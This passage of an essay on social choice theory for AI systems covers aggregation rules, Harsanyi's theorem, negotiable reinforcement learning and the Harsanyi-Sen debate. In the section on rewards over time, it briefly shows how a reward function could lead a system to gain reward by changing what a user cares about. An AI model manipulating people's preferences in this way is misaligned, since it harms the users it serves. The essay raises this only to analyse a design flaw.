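The proof shows that options with equal totals must tie. Lowering both numbers in X, (6, 2), by 1 gives (5, 1), which has the same total as Y, (3, 3). By anonymity, (5, 1) ties with (1, 5). Subtracting 1 from the first person's utility and 3 from the second person's in both (1, 5) and (3, 3) gives (0, 2) and (2, 0). This cannot affect the ranking, because only gains are comparable between people. The new options differ only in who gets what, so they tie, which means (1, 5) ties with (3, 3) and so does (5, 1). X is better than (5, 1) for both people, so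 it must rank above Y. For larger groups, the proof repeats the sorting and subtracting until only zeros remain.

Without anonymity, the rule can give people different weights, including zero for everyone but one person, which is dictatorship again. John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from preferences over lotteries. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) shows that the independence axiom for the group's ranking of lotteries plays the same role in his result as comparable gains do here.

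The invariance condition in Milnor's argument excludes any concern for who is worse off, as d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge, so the sum does not follow from what is measurable alone. Subtracting 1 from one person's numbers and 3 from another's is harmless only if it does not matter which of them has less. Someone who favours Y because Ben does badly under X will reject that step, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

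It also matters why levels are missing. Roberts distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from comparisons that are meaningful but unavailable. If Ana's and Ben's levels are merely unknown, the theorem describes what a designer can do with current evidence, and better evidence could justify a different rule.

### Maximin and leximin

If only levels are comparable, the numbers for X and Y show that under X, Ben is worse off than either person is under Y, and Ana is better off than either. The group must make the same choice for any four numbers in that pattern. If it favours Y, it must also favour (3, 3) over (1,000,000, 2.99), so no gain to Ana can outweigh even the smallest loss to Ben. If it favours X, it must also favour (3.01, −1,000,000) over (3, 3), so no loss to Ben can outweigh even the smallest gain to Ana.

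Blackorby and Bossert give the general theorem that, under anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and comparable levels, the rule must pick one position in the order of people, anywhere from worst off to best off, and rank options by the utility of whoever occupies it. Roberts notes that maximin is the only such rule if the interests of a worse-off person must count at least as much as those of a better-off person.

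Adding a person with nothing at stake can change maximin's ranking. Suppose a third colleague, Carla, has a utility of 1 under both schedules. X is then (6, 2, 1) and Y is (3, 3, 1), and maximin ranks them equal, although it favoured Y before Carla joined. Leximin still favours Y because it breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest utilities, which are 3 under Y and 2 under X.

In the same 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that leximin is the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, invariance for comparable levels, separability and minimal equity. Separability requires that the utility levels of people unaffected by the choice make no difference to the ranking. Minimal equity excludes leximax, which gives priority to the best off. The sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so under these conditions the two rules differ only in the comparisons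 they need.

A drawback of leximin is that tiny changes in utility can reverse a ranking. It ranks both (3.001, 4) and (3.0000001, 4) above (3, 6), but ranks (3, 4) below (3, 6). Any error in measuring the worst-off person's utility could therefore change the outcome, however much is at stake for the other person.

### What full comparability adds

When levels and gains are both comparable, the range of available rules depends on separability, as Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978. For three or more people, anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability leave only leximin and rules that rank options by total utility whenever the totals differ. Without separability, rank-weighted sums are possible. For example, a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off person and 1/3 on the better-off gives X a score of 3.33 and Y a score of 3.

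Even these rules cannot take some features of a distribution into account. Roberts considers a rule that ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 gives (10, 10) and (9, 12), so those must tie too. Doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 gives (10, 10) and (6, 18), which must also tie. The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as the gap widens. It also cannot depend on whether everyone is poor or rich, because adding the same amount to all utilities leaves every comparison of levels and gains unchanged.

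### The product and a fixed zero

A fixed zero provides information that full comparability lacks. Blackorby and Bossert report that with a fixed zero, a shared unit and at least three people, a rule can satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability by raising each person's utility to some positive power and adding the results. A matching formula covers negative utilities. The ordinary sum is the case where the power is 1.

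The product needs a fixed zero but no shared unit. X gives Ana twice as much utility as Y (6/3) and Ben two-thirds as much, and 2 × 2/3 is more than 1, so the product ranks X above Y. These ratios do not depend on either person's unit. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive the product from the theorem about sums by taking logarithms. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten adds ln 10 to their logarithms under both schedules. If a rule's ranking does not depend on each person's unit, it must therefore stay the same when a constant is added to one person's logarithms, just as the sum's ranking stays the same when a constant is added to one person's utilities. With continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity, the only such rule for positive utilities is the sum of logarithms, which gives the same ranking as the product.

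This is consistent with Sen's result, even though nobody has compared Ana's unit with Ben's, because a fixed zero gives each person a third reference point and makes ratios meaningful even when there are only two options. In John Nash's bargaining theory, the zero is what each person gets if they fail to agree. For the calendar system, it might be having no meeting. The choice of zero matters, because adding 5 to Ana's numbers, which is the same as lowering her zero by 5, reverses the result. The product also doesn't sensibly rank options below the zero, since (−3) × (−3) equals 3 × 3.

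A shared zero is not enough if it can move. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that if units can differ between people and all the zeros can shift together, the rule must also ignore separate shifts of each person's zero. For example, adding 1 to everyone's utility, multiplying Ben's by ten and then subtracting 1 from everyone's leaves Ana's unchanged but multiplies Ben's original utility by ten and adds 9. The designer is then back in the second row of the table, where dictatorship is the only possible rule.

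### Rewards for decisions over time

An AI system that acts repeatedly may change what people want. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, extend the conditions for the sum to this setting. In their Markov decision process, each state consists of one utility function per person, and each action is an option for the group. The action brings an immediate reward and affects which utility functions people will have next.

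A reward function ranks the available actions in each state. Kulkarni and Neth require this ranking to satisfy weak Pareto, independence, anonymity and invariance for comparable gains. They prove that a reward function meets these conditions if and only if it ranks the actions in every state by total utility. They call such rewards quasi-utilitarian and write them as f(total utility), where f is strictly increasing.

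The proof does not fully support that formula, because the conditions restrict only how actions rank within a state, and f could differ between states. For example, the reward could equal total utility, plus 100 in any state where Ben has no preference about meeting times. This reward meets every condition, since the 100 applies to all actions in that state, but a system that maximises long-run reward could gain by making Ben stop caring about meeting times. The offset b(x) for each prompt was harmless in training a language model because the model's responses did not affect which prompts arrived, whereas here actions affect which state comes next.

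Even if f is the same in every state, the conditions do not determine which policy is best. Kulkarni and Neth propose maximising the expected discounted sum of f(total utility). Two quasi-utilitarian rewards can rank known totals the same way but rank gambles differently, as the product and the sum of logarithms do. For example, a certain total of 8 ranks above an equal chance of 12 or 2 if f leaves totals unchanged, but below it if f cubes them.

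The best long-run policy can also select an action that everyone currently likes less, if it leads to a future in which people are much better satisfied. Parkes and Procaccia, who studied a similar model with ordinal preferences, held that an organisation should never choose an option when all its members prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth reject this principle for long-run welfare. Their position is convincing if the utilities cover only immediate effects, since people might change their minds once they learn what comes later. It is harder to defend when people know the consequences and still prefer the other option, because the system would then override a unanimous, informed preference to satisfy preferences that its own action will create.

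## Harsanyi's argument from shared indifference to a weighted sum

D'Aspremont and Gevers obtained the sum by assuming that gains, but not levels, are comparable between people. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, had already reached a weighted sum with no assumption about comparisons. He used three premises about preferences among lotteries:

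1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The group's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group ranks them equally (Pareto indifference).

By the first two premises, each person i has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function uᵢ, and the group has one as well, W. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem states that there are weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

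W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

The weights are the same for every outcome, and the constant makes no difference to any ranking. None of the premises mentions adding utilities.

### Why the group's utility must be a weighted sum

Ana and Ben each have a utility of 0.7 for noon, on a scale from their own worst hour to their own best. We now add a fourth slot, 10 p.m., which Ana likes no better than 5 p.m. and Ben likes no better than 8 a.m. A designer who wants to reward compromise assigns the group scores in the last column.

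| Hour | Ana | Ben | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 5 p.m. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 p.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coin toss between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. is worth 0.5 to each person. So is a lottery that gives noon with probability 5/7 and 10 p.m. otherwise, since 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5. Both people are indifferent between them, but the group's expected score is 1 for the coin toss and 1.43 for the other lottery, which violates Pareto indifference. The only score for noon that removes the violation is 1.4, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 1, a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1. If the designer had instead scored 8 a.m. at 3 and 5 p.m. at 1, noon would have to score 2.8, which is 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.

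The general proof constructs such a pair of lotteries whenever W is not a weighted sum. Each person's utilities form a list with one number per outcome, as do the group's, and the proof adds a list of ones to the people's lists. If the group's list is not a linear combination of these lists, there is a list d that gives zero when multiplied entry by entry with any of them and summed, but not when multiplied with the group's list and summed. Because of the list of ones, the entries of d add up to zero. Its positive entries, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities of one lottery, and its negative entries, with their signs reversed and the same scaling, are those of another. Everyone is indifferent between the two lotteries, but the group is not. In the example, d is (−0.7, 1, −0.7, 0.4), and dividing by 1.4 gives the two lotteries above.

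In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a proof that needs no linear algebra. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. One coin toss gives either both people their fruit or both a coconut. Another gives exactly one of them their fruit and the other a coconut. Each person has a half chance of their fruit either way, so the tosses are equally good for the group. If two coconuts count as 0, the value of satisfying both people must equal the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group must rank lotteries over Ann's fruit as she does, so the value of satisfying her alone is her utility times a fixed weight.

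This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's original proof also relied on such an assumption, which he did not state until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, since ethical theory can cover situations that are merely possible. The theorem holds without the assumption, but may then rule out very little. With only the original three hours, for example, Ana and Ben are never both indifferent between two different lotteries, and every group score, including one that gives noon a large bonus, is some weighted sum of their utilities plus a constant. A designer with a short menu of outcomes and many users with varied tastes is in the same position. The theorem constrains that designer only if the system's scores must also make sense for outcomes outside the menu.

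### What the weights leave open

Pareto indifference allows the weights to be positive, negative, or zero. The group score u(Ana) − u(Ben) satisfies it, because if both people are indifferent between two lotteries, the difference is the same for both lotteries. So does a score that ignores Ben, or one that ranks everything equally. Pitis chose Pareto indifference because it leaves the group free to rank options the opposite way from a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent.

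Strong Pareto removes this freedom. If only Ben cares about a choice, the group must side with him, so his weight must be positive. Harsanyi suggested this addition in a footnote to the 1955 paper. Even strong Pareto may not determine every weight. If Ben and Carla have identical preferences, only the sum of their weights matters. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, the weights are unique up to a common scale when, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

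Even unique positive weights do not show how one person's gain compares with another's, because each person's unit is still arbitrary. If someone multiplies Ben's utilities by ten, his weight falls to a tenth. The premises also do not determine the group's ranking. In the example, any positive scores for 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. are acceptable as long as noon's score fits them. The designer still has to decide how much Ana's best hour counts against Ben's, which is what Ana and Ben originally disagreed about.

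Philosophers have disagreed about how the theorem relates to interpersonal comparisons. John Broome held that it presupposes them. Richard Jeffrey thought that one could derive them from people's preferences and a group ranking judged to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. Harsanyi himself argued by analogy with probability. A rational person who lacks the evidence to assign probabilities to hypotheses must still act as if they had assigned them, and he thought a rational and impartial person must likewise act as if they had compared utilities. This fits an AI system well, since its behaviour reveals a rate of exchange between Ana's utility and Ben's whether or not anyone has defended that rate.

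Equal weights require an additional premise about persons. D'Aspremont and Mongin add one in response to Amartya Sen, who objected that the theorem lets the weights depend on the utility functions they multiply. They require a single rule that covers all the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions that could represent people's preferences and considers only the utility numbers. The weights then cannot vary with the choice of utility functions, and anonymity makes them equal. But anonymity treats a utility of 1 for Ana the same as a utility of 1 for Ben, so the utilities must already be on a common scale. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom for cases where two people disagree and everyone else is indifferent, which gives a sum of utilities with each person's scale running from 0 to 1.

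Gustafsson and Kowalczyk start from comparable levels of well-being and assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. For example, Ana at a low level and Ben at a high one is as good as the reverse. By Harsanyi's theorem, with the weights built into the units, the two outcomes have equal sums of utilities. Moving from the low level to the high one must therefore add as much utility for Ben as for Ana. Comparisons of levels thus produce comparisons of gains in utility, though whether the sum of utilities is also a sum of well-being is a separate dispute.

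### The argument about a friendly AI

The theorem entered discussions of AI alignment partly through a LessWrong post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to align AI with what humanity would endorse on reflection. The post concerns a "friendly AI" that must combine everyone's preferences into one utility function. It anticipates that readers will dislike using a sum and argues that any alternative could lead the AI to a choice that is worse for every person.

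The post replaces Pareto indifference with two other premises that imply it. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI. The second is that there is at least one pair of options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. If we mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must prefer it too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI cannot prefer B to A. The same argument with C and D swapped shows that it cannot prefer A to B either.

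The designer's bonus for compromise can make the system choose against the wishes of both people it serves. A lottery that gives noon with probability 60% and 10 p.m. otherwise is worth 0.42 to each person, so both prefer the coin toss between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., which is worth 0.5. But with noon scored at 2, the lottery has a group score of 1.2 and the coin toss has 1, so the system would choose the lottery.

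The post applies the same reasoning to proposals to add a term for equality. It argues that equality matters only because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already include that aversion. This view of equality is not part of the theorem, and someone who values equality for other reasons can reject it, but they still have to explain why the system should sometimes take a lottery that everyone opposes.

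Commenters raised the "utility monster", a being that gains far more utility from resources than anyone else and so would receive nearly everything. The author replied that one could multiply the monster's utility function by a small coefficient. This works, but the weights then have to come from outside the argument, and most of what people fear about sums depends on those weights. Another commenter pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, and the author added this premise. Without it, anyone could shift the total in their favour by creating people or changing people's preferences.

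### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's premises assume that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what happens when two parties share one machine but disagree about the facts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the problem with a robot that will give a whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob or split it between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will turn out to be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

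If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. It gives Bob every cake if Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, splits every cake if her share is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice every cake if it is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but however the robot breaks the ties, one person never gets more than half a cake and so expects at most 20.

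The robot can carry out the bet if it changes the weights after seeing the cake's colour. Critch and Russell prove that if a policy cannot be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, it must weight each party in proportion to that party's initial weight times the probability the party had assigned to what the machine has observed. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour.

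| Action after seeing red | Alice | Bob | Score, weights ½ and ½ | Score, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Split | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

A second, independent observation that Alice also considered nine times as likely as Bob did would make the ratio 81 to 1. The machine must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action will serve that party. If the parties have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets in a small environment.

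Evaluated before the machine acts, the policy maximises a sum, with fixed weights, of each party's expected utility, calculated with that party's own beliefs. The weights have to shift only when the machine recalculates its choice after each observation, as a machine that keeps learning will do.

It is less clear whether a designer should want such a machine. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while splitting the cake produces 40. Both parties expect to gain from the bet only because their beliefs contradict each other. Pitis objects that the bargain is socially worse when the machine has better information than the parties do, and recommends trying to unify their beliefs. The LessWrong post similarly proposes applying unanimity to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did.

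Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the general conflict between two approaches. One respects unanimous preferences as they stand before the uncertainty is resolved. The other respects unanimity about final outcomes and uses a principle of rational choice for the group. The two are compatible when probabilities are given but not when people have their own probabilities, which is essentially why Harsanyi's theorem fails in that case.

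Critch's reason for respecting people's own beliefs is political. He considers two states deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race each other to build separate ones. They will share only if both find the deal attractive beforehand, which depends on what they actually believe. The bet is a good policy if unanimity matters because the parties must consent, but not if it matters as evidence of what is good for them, since a unanimous preference based on a mistake is weak evidence. Critch and Russell acknowledge that even the argument from consent has a weakness, because the parties must still be willing to keep the agreement after one of them has lost the bet. Their theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and continues to disagree.

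### When people discount the future differently

Similar trouble arises if people agree on the probabilities but differ in patience. Pitis considers an agent with two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values, as Harsanyi's theorem recommends, gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value today |
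|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again, and it ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis excludes this by adding a premise of dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's preferences. If the group's ranking must depend only on the current state, the premises can't all hold for every combination of individual preferences, because the group's discount factor would have to equal each person's, and these can differ. A household robot serving a patient wife and an impatient husband has the same problem as the agent that procrastinates.

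The solution is again to let the weights depend on the past. At each step, the system multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, and working at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent sticks to its plan. The system needs to store only one extra number per person.

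This repair favours more patient preferences. After ten steps, the ratio of the weights is about 357 to 1 in favour of work. It also commits the system permanently to the preferences people had at the start, and Pitis doubts that one generation should have to carry out its ancestors' wishes. Pitis therefore proposes letting the influence of earlier weights fade gradually, which makes the system slightly less consistent. Assigning everyone the same discount factor, much as one can assign everyone the same probabilities, would avoid the problem entirely. But someone would have to justify that factor to people who don't share it.

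### Objections to the premises

People violate the first premise, as in Allais's lotteries, and often have no complete ranking at all. The LessWrong post's author replied that only an agent who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions has coherent preferences to aggregate. Another commenter disagreed, because a ranking can be complete and transitive without satisfying the conditions about lotteries.

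Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, show how much of Harsanyi's result holds without completeness. They describe each person by a set of utility functions. The person likes one lottery at least as much as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Suppose Ana cannot decide whether noon is worth 0.3 or 0.7 to her. An earlier result by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon implies that, under the usual Pareto principle, each of the group's utility functions must be a weighted sum of functions taken from the individuals' sets. But the group may ignore some of those functions, so the calendar system could use only 0.7. Kurata and Nakamura add the requirement that if nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group must not do so either. The system must then keep a weighted sum for each of Ana's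 possible values, and these sums can rank the possible bookings differently.

The second premise, that the group itself satisfies the conditions, is harder to defend than it looks. In an example from the comments on the LessWrong post, one agent wants to turn 90% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of getting its way. An AI that chooses paperclips or staples outright leaves one of them with nothing, so only a lottery between the two leaves neither worse off than fighting. But an AI that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions cannot prefer a lottery to both of its prizes. The agents could toss a coin first and then build an AI for the winner, but the commenter answered that such an AI does not represent their joint preferences, since the fairness lies entirely in the toss. Peter Diamond had used a related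 case about fair chances to object to the independence condition in 1967.

Some defenders try to derive the sum from weaker premises. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) relies on a premise that compares prospects only for people who are certain to exist, and only by stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Stochastic dominance is less controversial than expected utility because even a very cautious person can accept it.

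Other critics accept Pareto principles for known outcomes but reject them for lotteries. The coin toss between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. is certain to leave one colleague with a 0 and the other with a 1, while the lottery between noon and 10 p.m. leaves them equal whatever happens. Someone who cares how people end up might prefer the second, even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent beforehand. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the Pareto principle for lotteries as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that a group has no interests apart from those of its members. But the critic can be an individualist too, because the person who ends up with the 0 has a complaint, and individualism does not settle whether the group should consult people before or after the draw.

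### The case against aggregating preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aligning AI with aggregate preferences at all. One reason is that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare, but developers collect judgements of many kinds. If users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, counting their answers equally may measure enjoyment well, but it leaves out the claims of copyright holders. If most annotators fail to notice a form of discrimination, counting their judgements of harm equally will build that failure into the system. They suggest giving copyright holders a veto, or giving more say to the people a harm affects most.

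A defender of Harsanyi can accept all of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure a system uses from the standard by which people judge its results. Someone whose standard is a weighted sum of welfare can support a veto if it tends to increase that sum.

Their political objection is that a single AI optimising humanity's preferences would face an intractable planning problem, concentrate enormous power and go against the incentives of every developer able to build it. They prefer many systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. For instance, an assistant would avoid harmful language, and a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. These are good reasons not to build a universal planner, but Harsanyi's premises don't call for one, since they apply equally to managing a calendar shared by two people.

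The deeper disagreement is about comparing one person's preferences with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such comparisons need a normative justification that utility theory cannot provide, and they expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale of value. The theorem supports the first point, since it does not determine the weights. A defender can reply, as Harsanyi does, that a system that satisfies the premises will behave as if someone had chosen weights, so declining to choose them does not avoid the comparison. Negotiation may not avoid it either. Where people do not actually agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the norms people would hypothetically agree to, which depend on how much each person stands to lose without a deal.

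A system can avoid both weights and opposition to unanimous preferences by giving up continuity for the group. Suppose it ranks lotteries by the copyright holder's expected utility and uses everyone else's total only to break ties. It never goes against a unanimous preference, because any such preference includes the copyright holder's, and it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. The LessWrong post's warning therefore depends on continuity as well as unanimity. But under this rule, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trivial loss to the copyright holder outweighs any benefit to everyone else, which few contractualists would accept.

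## Whether utilitarian and priority-weighted sums really differ

Suppose an AI system divides a resource between Ana and Ben, and let w be the number of units a person receives. A utilitarian designer believes that each extra unit does less good than the last, so that a person with w units has a well-being of √w. She tells the system to maximise expected total well-being. A prioritarian designer believes that every unit does the same amount of good, so that well-being is w. But he also holds that a gain matters more the worse off the person is, a view the philosopher Derek Parfit made prominent in a 1991 lecture. He therefore tells the system to maximise the expected sum of the square roots of their well-being.

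| | Utilitarian designer | Prioritarian designer |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of a person with w units | √w | w |
| Contribution of that well-being to the score | the same number | its square root |
| Score of (16, 4) | 4 + 2 = 6 | √16 + √4 = 6 |
| Score of (9, 9) | 3 + 3 = 6 | √9 + √9 = 6 |

The designers disagree about the size of gains within a single life, but not about comparisons between people, since both assume that the same number of units is equally good for Ana and Ben.

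The two specifications give every outcome the same score, so they also agree about every lottery, unlike the product and the sum of logarithms. Both rank (16, 4) equal to (9, 9), so under either one, making Ana and Ben equal makes up for a loss of two units in total. The system maximises the same function either way, so no new environment or change in training can separate them. A designer who prefers one description to the other may not have made any choice.

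The usual formal test for telling the two theories apart does not help, because whether the designers' shared function passes it depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) identifies this test as the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which an outcome improves when well-being moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with none lost and the gap between them shrinking. Prioritarians accept the principle, while utilitarians reject it because such a transfer leaves total well-being unchanged. Suppose three units move from Ana to Ben, so that (16, 4) becomes (13, 7) and the score rises from 6 to 6.25. The prioritarian designer sees a pure transfer of well-being that improves the outcome. The utilitarian designer sees Ben gain 0.65 units of well-being and Ana lose 0.39, which raises the total.

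The same trick works for any priority-weighted sum. If we redefine each well-being number as the old number after priority weighting, the priority-weighted sum becomes a plain sum of the new numbers. The encyclopedia attributes to John Broome the suspicion that prioritarianism is therefore no real alternative to utilitarianism. It replies on behalf of prioritarians that a measure of well-being must be plausible on its own, not rigged to fit a moral ranking, and that relative to any such measure, the sum and the priority-weighted sum are different rules. This reply works only if an independent measure exists. The obvious candidate is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, but economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it measures well-being.

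### The critique by Sen and Weymark

Suppose Ana is indifferent between 9 units for certain and a coin toss between 16 and 4, and all her other choices among lotteries fit the same pattern. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for w units is then √w. Suppose Ben has the same utility function. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group ranking that meets his premises must order outcomes by a weighted sum of these square roots. Harsanyi concluded that this justified utilitarianism.

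Amartya Sen disagreed, and his critique became better known after Weymark (1991) surveyed the dispute in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The critique's first premise, which simply restates the theorem, is that Harsanyi's sum adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which record how people choose among lotteries. On Ana's scale, going from 4 units to 9 is as large a gain as going from 9 to 16, but this adds no information about how much each gain matters to her. As Mongin and Pivato point out for a similar case, such a statement only rearranges the equation that describes the person's choice among lotteries.

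The next premise is that utilitarians want to add up well-being, which on this view is a different quantity from the utility in Harsanyi's theorem. On this view, there are facts about how much better one outcome is for Ana than another even if she never faces a lottery. The last premise is that Harsanyi's argument doesn't show that the two quantities coincide. They rank sure outcomes in the same order, but so do √w and w, which are different quantities. So the theorem may have established a sum of something other than well-being, in which case it doesn't establish utilitarianism.

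Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate this objection from a related one that they credit to Weymark. The conditions on Ana's preferences do not require us to represent them by an expected utility. Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951 that one could square the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and describe the person as maximising the expected square root of the result. If we do this for Ana and Ben, their utilities become w and the group's score becomes a sum of square roots, which is the prioritarian designer's formula. Whether Harsanyi's formula is a plain sum therefore depends on a convention about how to write utilities down.

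Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls the missing premise in Harsanyi's argument Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli. The hypothesis is that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as the expected amount of good it will bring them. Broome finds this implausible on its face. If the goodness of a day depended only on the hours someone spent thinking about philosophy, the hypothesis would imply that one hour for certain was no better than an even chance of two hours or none. But risk to a person's good could itself be bad for them. Broome suspects that economists accepted the hypothesis because they use the word "utility" both for a person's good and for the numbers that represent preferences. Harsanyi had argued that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function measures the subjective importance of a person's goals, "as its name shows", but the name is not evidence of what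 the function measures. Broome does think that Harsanyi's own work contains the materials for a better defence.

The critique proves that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility need not measure welfare, but some of its supporters believe it proves more. Mongin and Pivato distinguish this logical claim from the factual claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does not measure welfare, which would need its own evidence.

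Still, the logical claim is enough to make the prioritarian designer's position coherent. He can say that well-being is w and that Ana and Ben are cautious about risks to it. He can even meet all of Harsanyi's premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prioritarianism notes that if people's caution has the same mathematical form as the priority weighting, the expected priority-weighted sum respects unanimous preferences among lotteries and the expected total of well-being does not. Suppose the choice is between 9.5 units each for certain and a coin toss over who gets 16 units and who gets 4. Ana and Ben both prefer the certain option, at 3.08 to 3 on their own scales, and the designers' shared function also ranks it higher, at 6.16 to 6. A system that added up w would choose the toss, at 20 to 19, even though both prefer the certain option.

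If Ana and Ben were instead indifferent to risk in w, both would prefer the toss, which offers each an average of 10. The shared function would still rank the toss lower, whichever designer had written it. Preferences about lotteries can therefore show that the function is wrong for Ana and Ben, but not which designer has described it correctly.

### Greaves's reply

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a definite quantity that his utilities could fail to measure. She begins by showing how badly the two sides understood each other. Sen invented a dialogue in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could represent if not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the other answers that they reflect his own view of people's welfare levels and the gaps between them. Harsanyi could not see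 the point of using someone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to represent their interests in every policy decision while refusing to call it their welfare, which he described as camouflage.

Greaves suggests that Harsanyi and Sen may have held different theories of what gives a term its content. An operationalist thinks that a term has definite content only if some procedure measures what it refers to. Choices among lotteries provide such a procedure for von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and Harsanyi may have been unable to find one for Sen's quantity. A primitivist thinks that a concept can be basic, meaning that we know by intuition when it applies and need no further check.

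She rejects both theories. Operationalism would make much of physics meaningless, since nobody can define mass by a measurement without also using concepts such as force. Primitivism is too permissive, since someone could feel confident that there is an answer to whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word with no other use, and that confidence would not give the question an answer.

Her own proposal is that the meaning of "well-being" was partly indeterminate before decision theory, much like the meaning of "size". Everyone can say which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the surface area or twice the volume. A cube that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide only on the first meaning, and ordinary usage does not select one. In the same way, usage may settle which of Ana's possible lives are better for her without settling the ratios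 between the gaps. Harsanyi then picked one of the permissible meanings and proved something about it, as physicists did with "mass" after relativity, when the old word turned out to fit two different quantities. On this account, whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility really is well-being is only a question about the meaning of a word.

The proposal would fail if something else fixed the scale, so Greaves looks for alternatives. A rival scale defined as, for instance, the square of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility still depends on the scale it is supposed to replace. She knows of only three attempts to define one independently.

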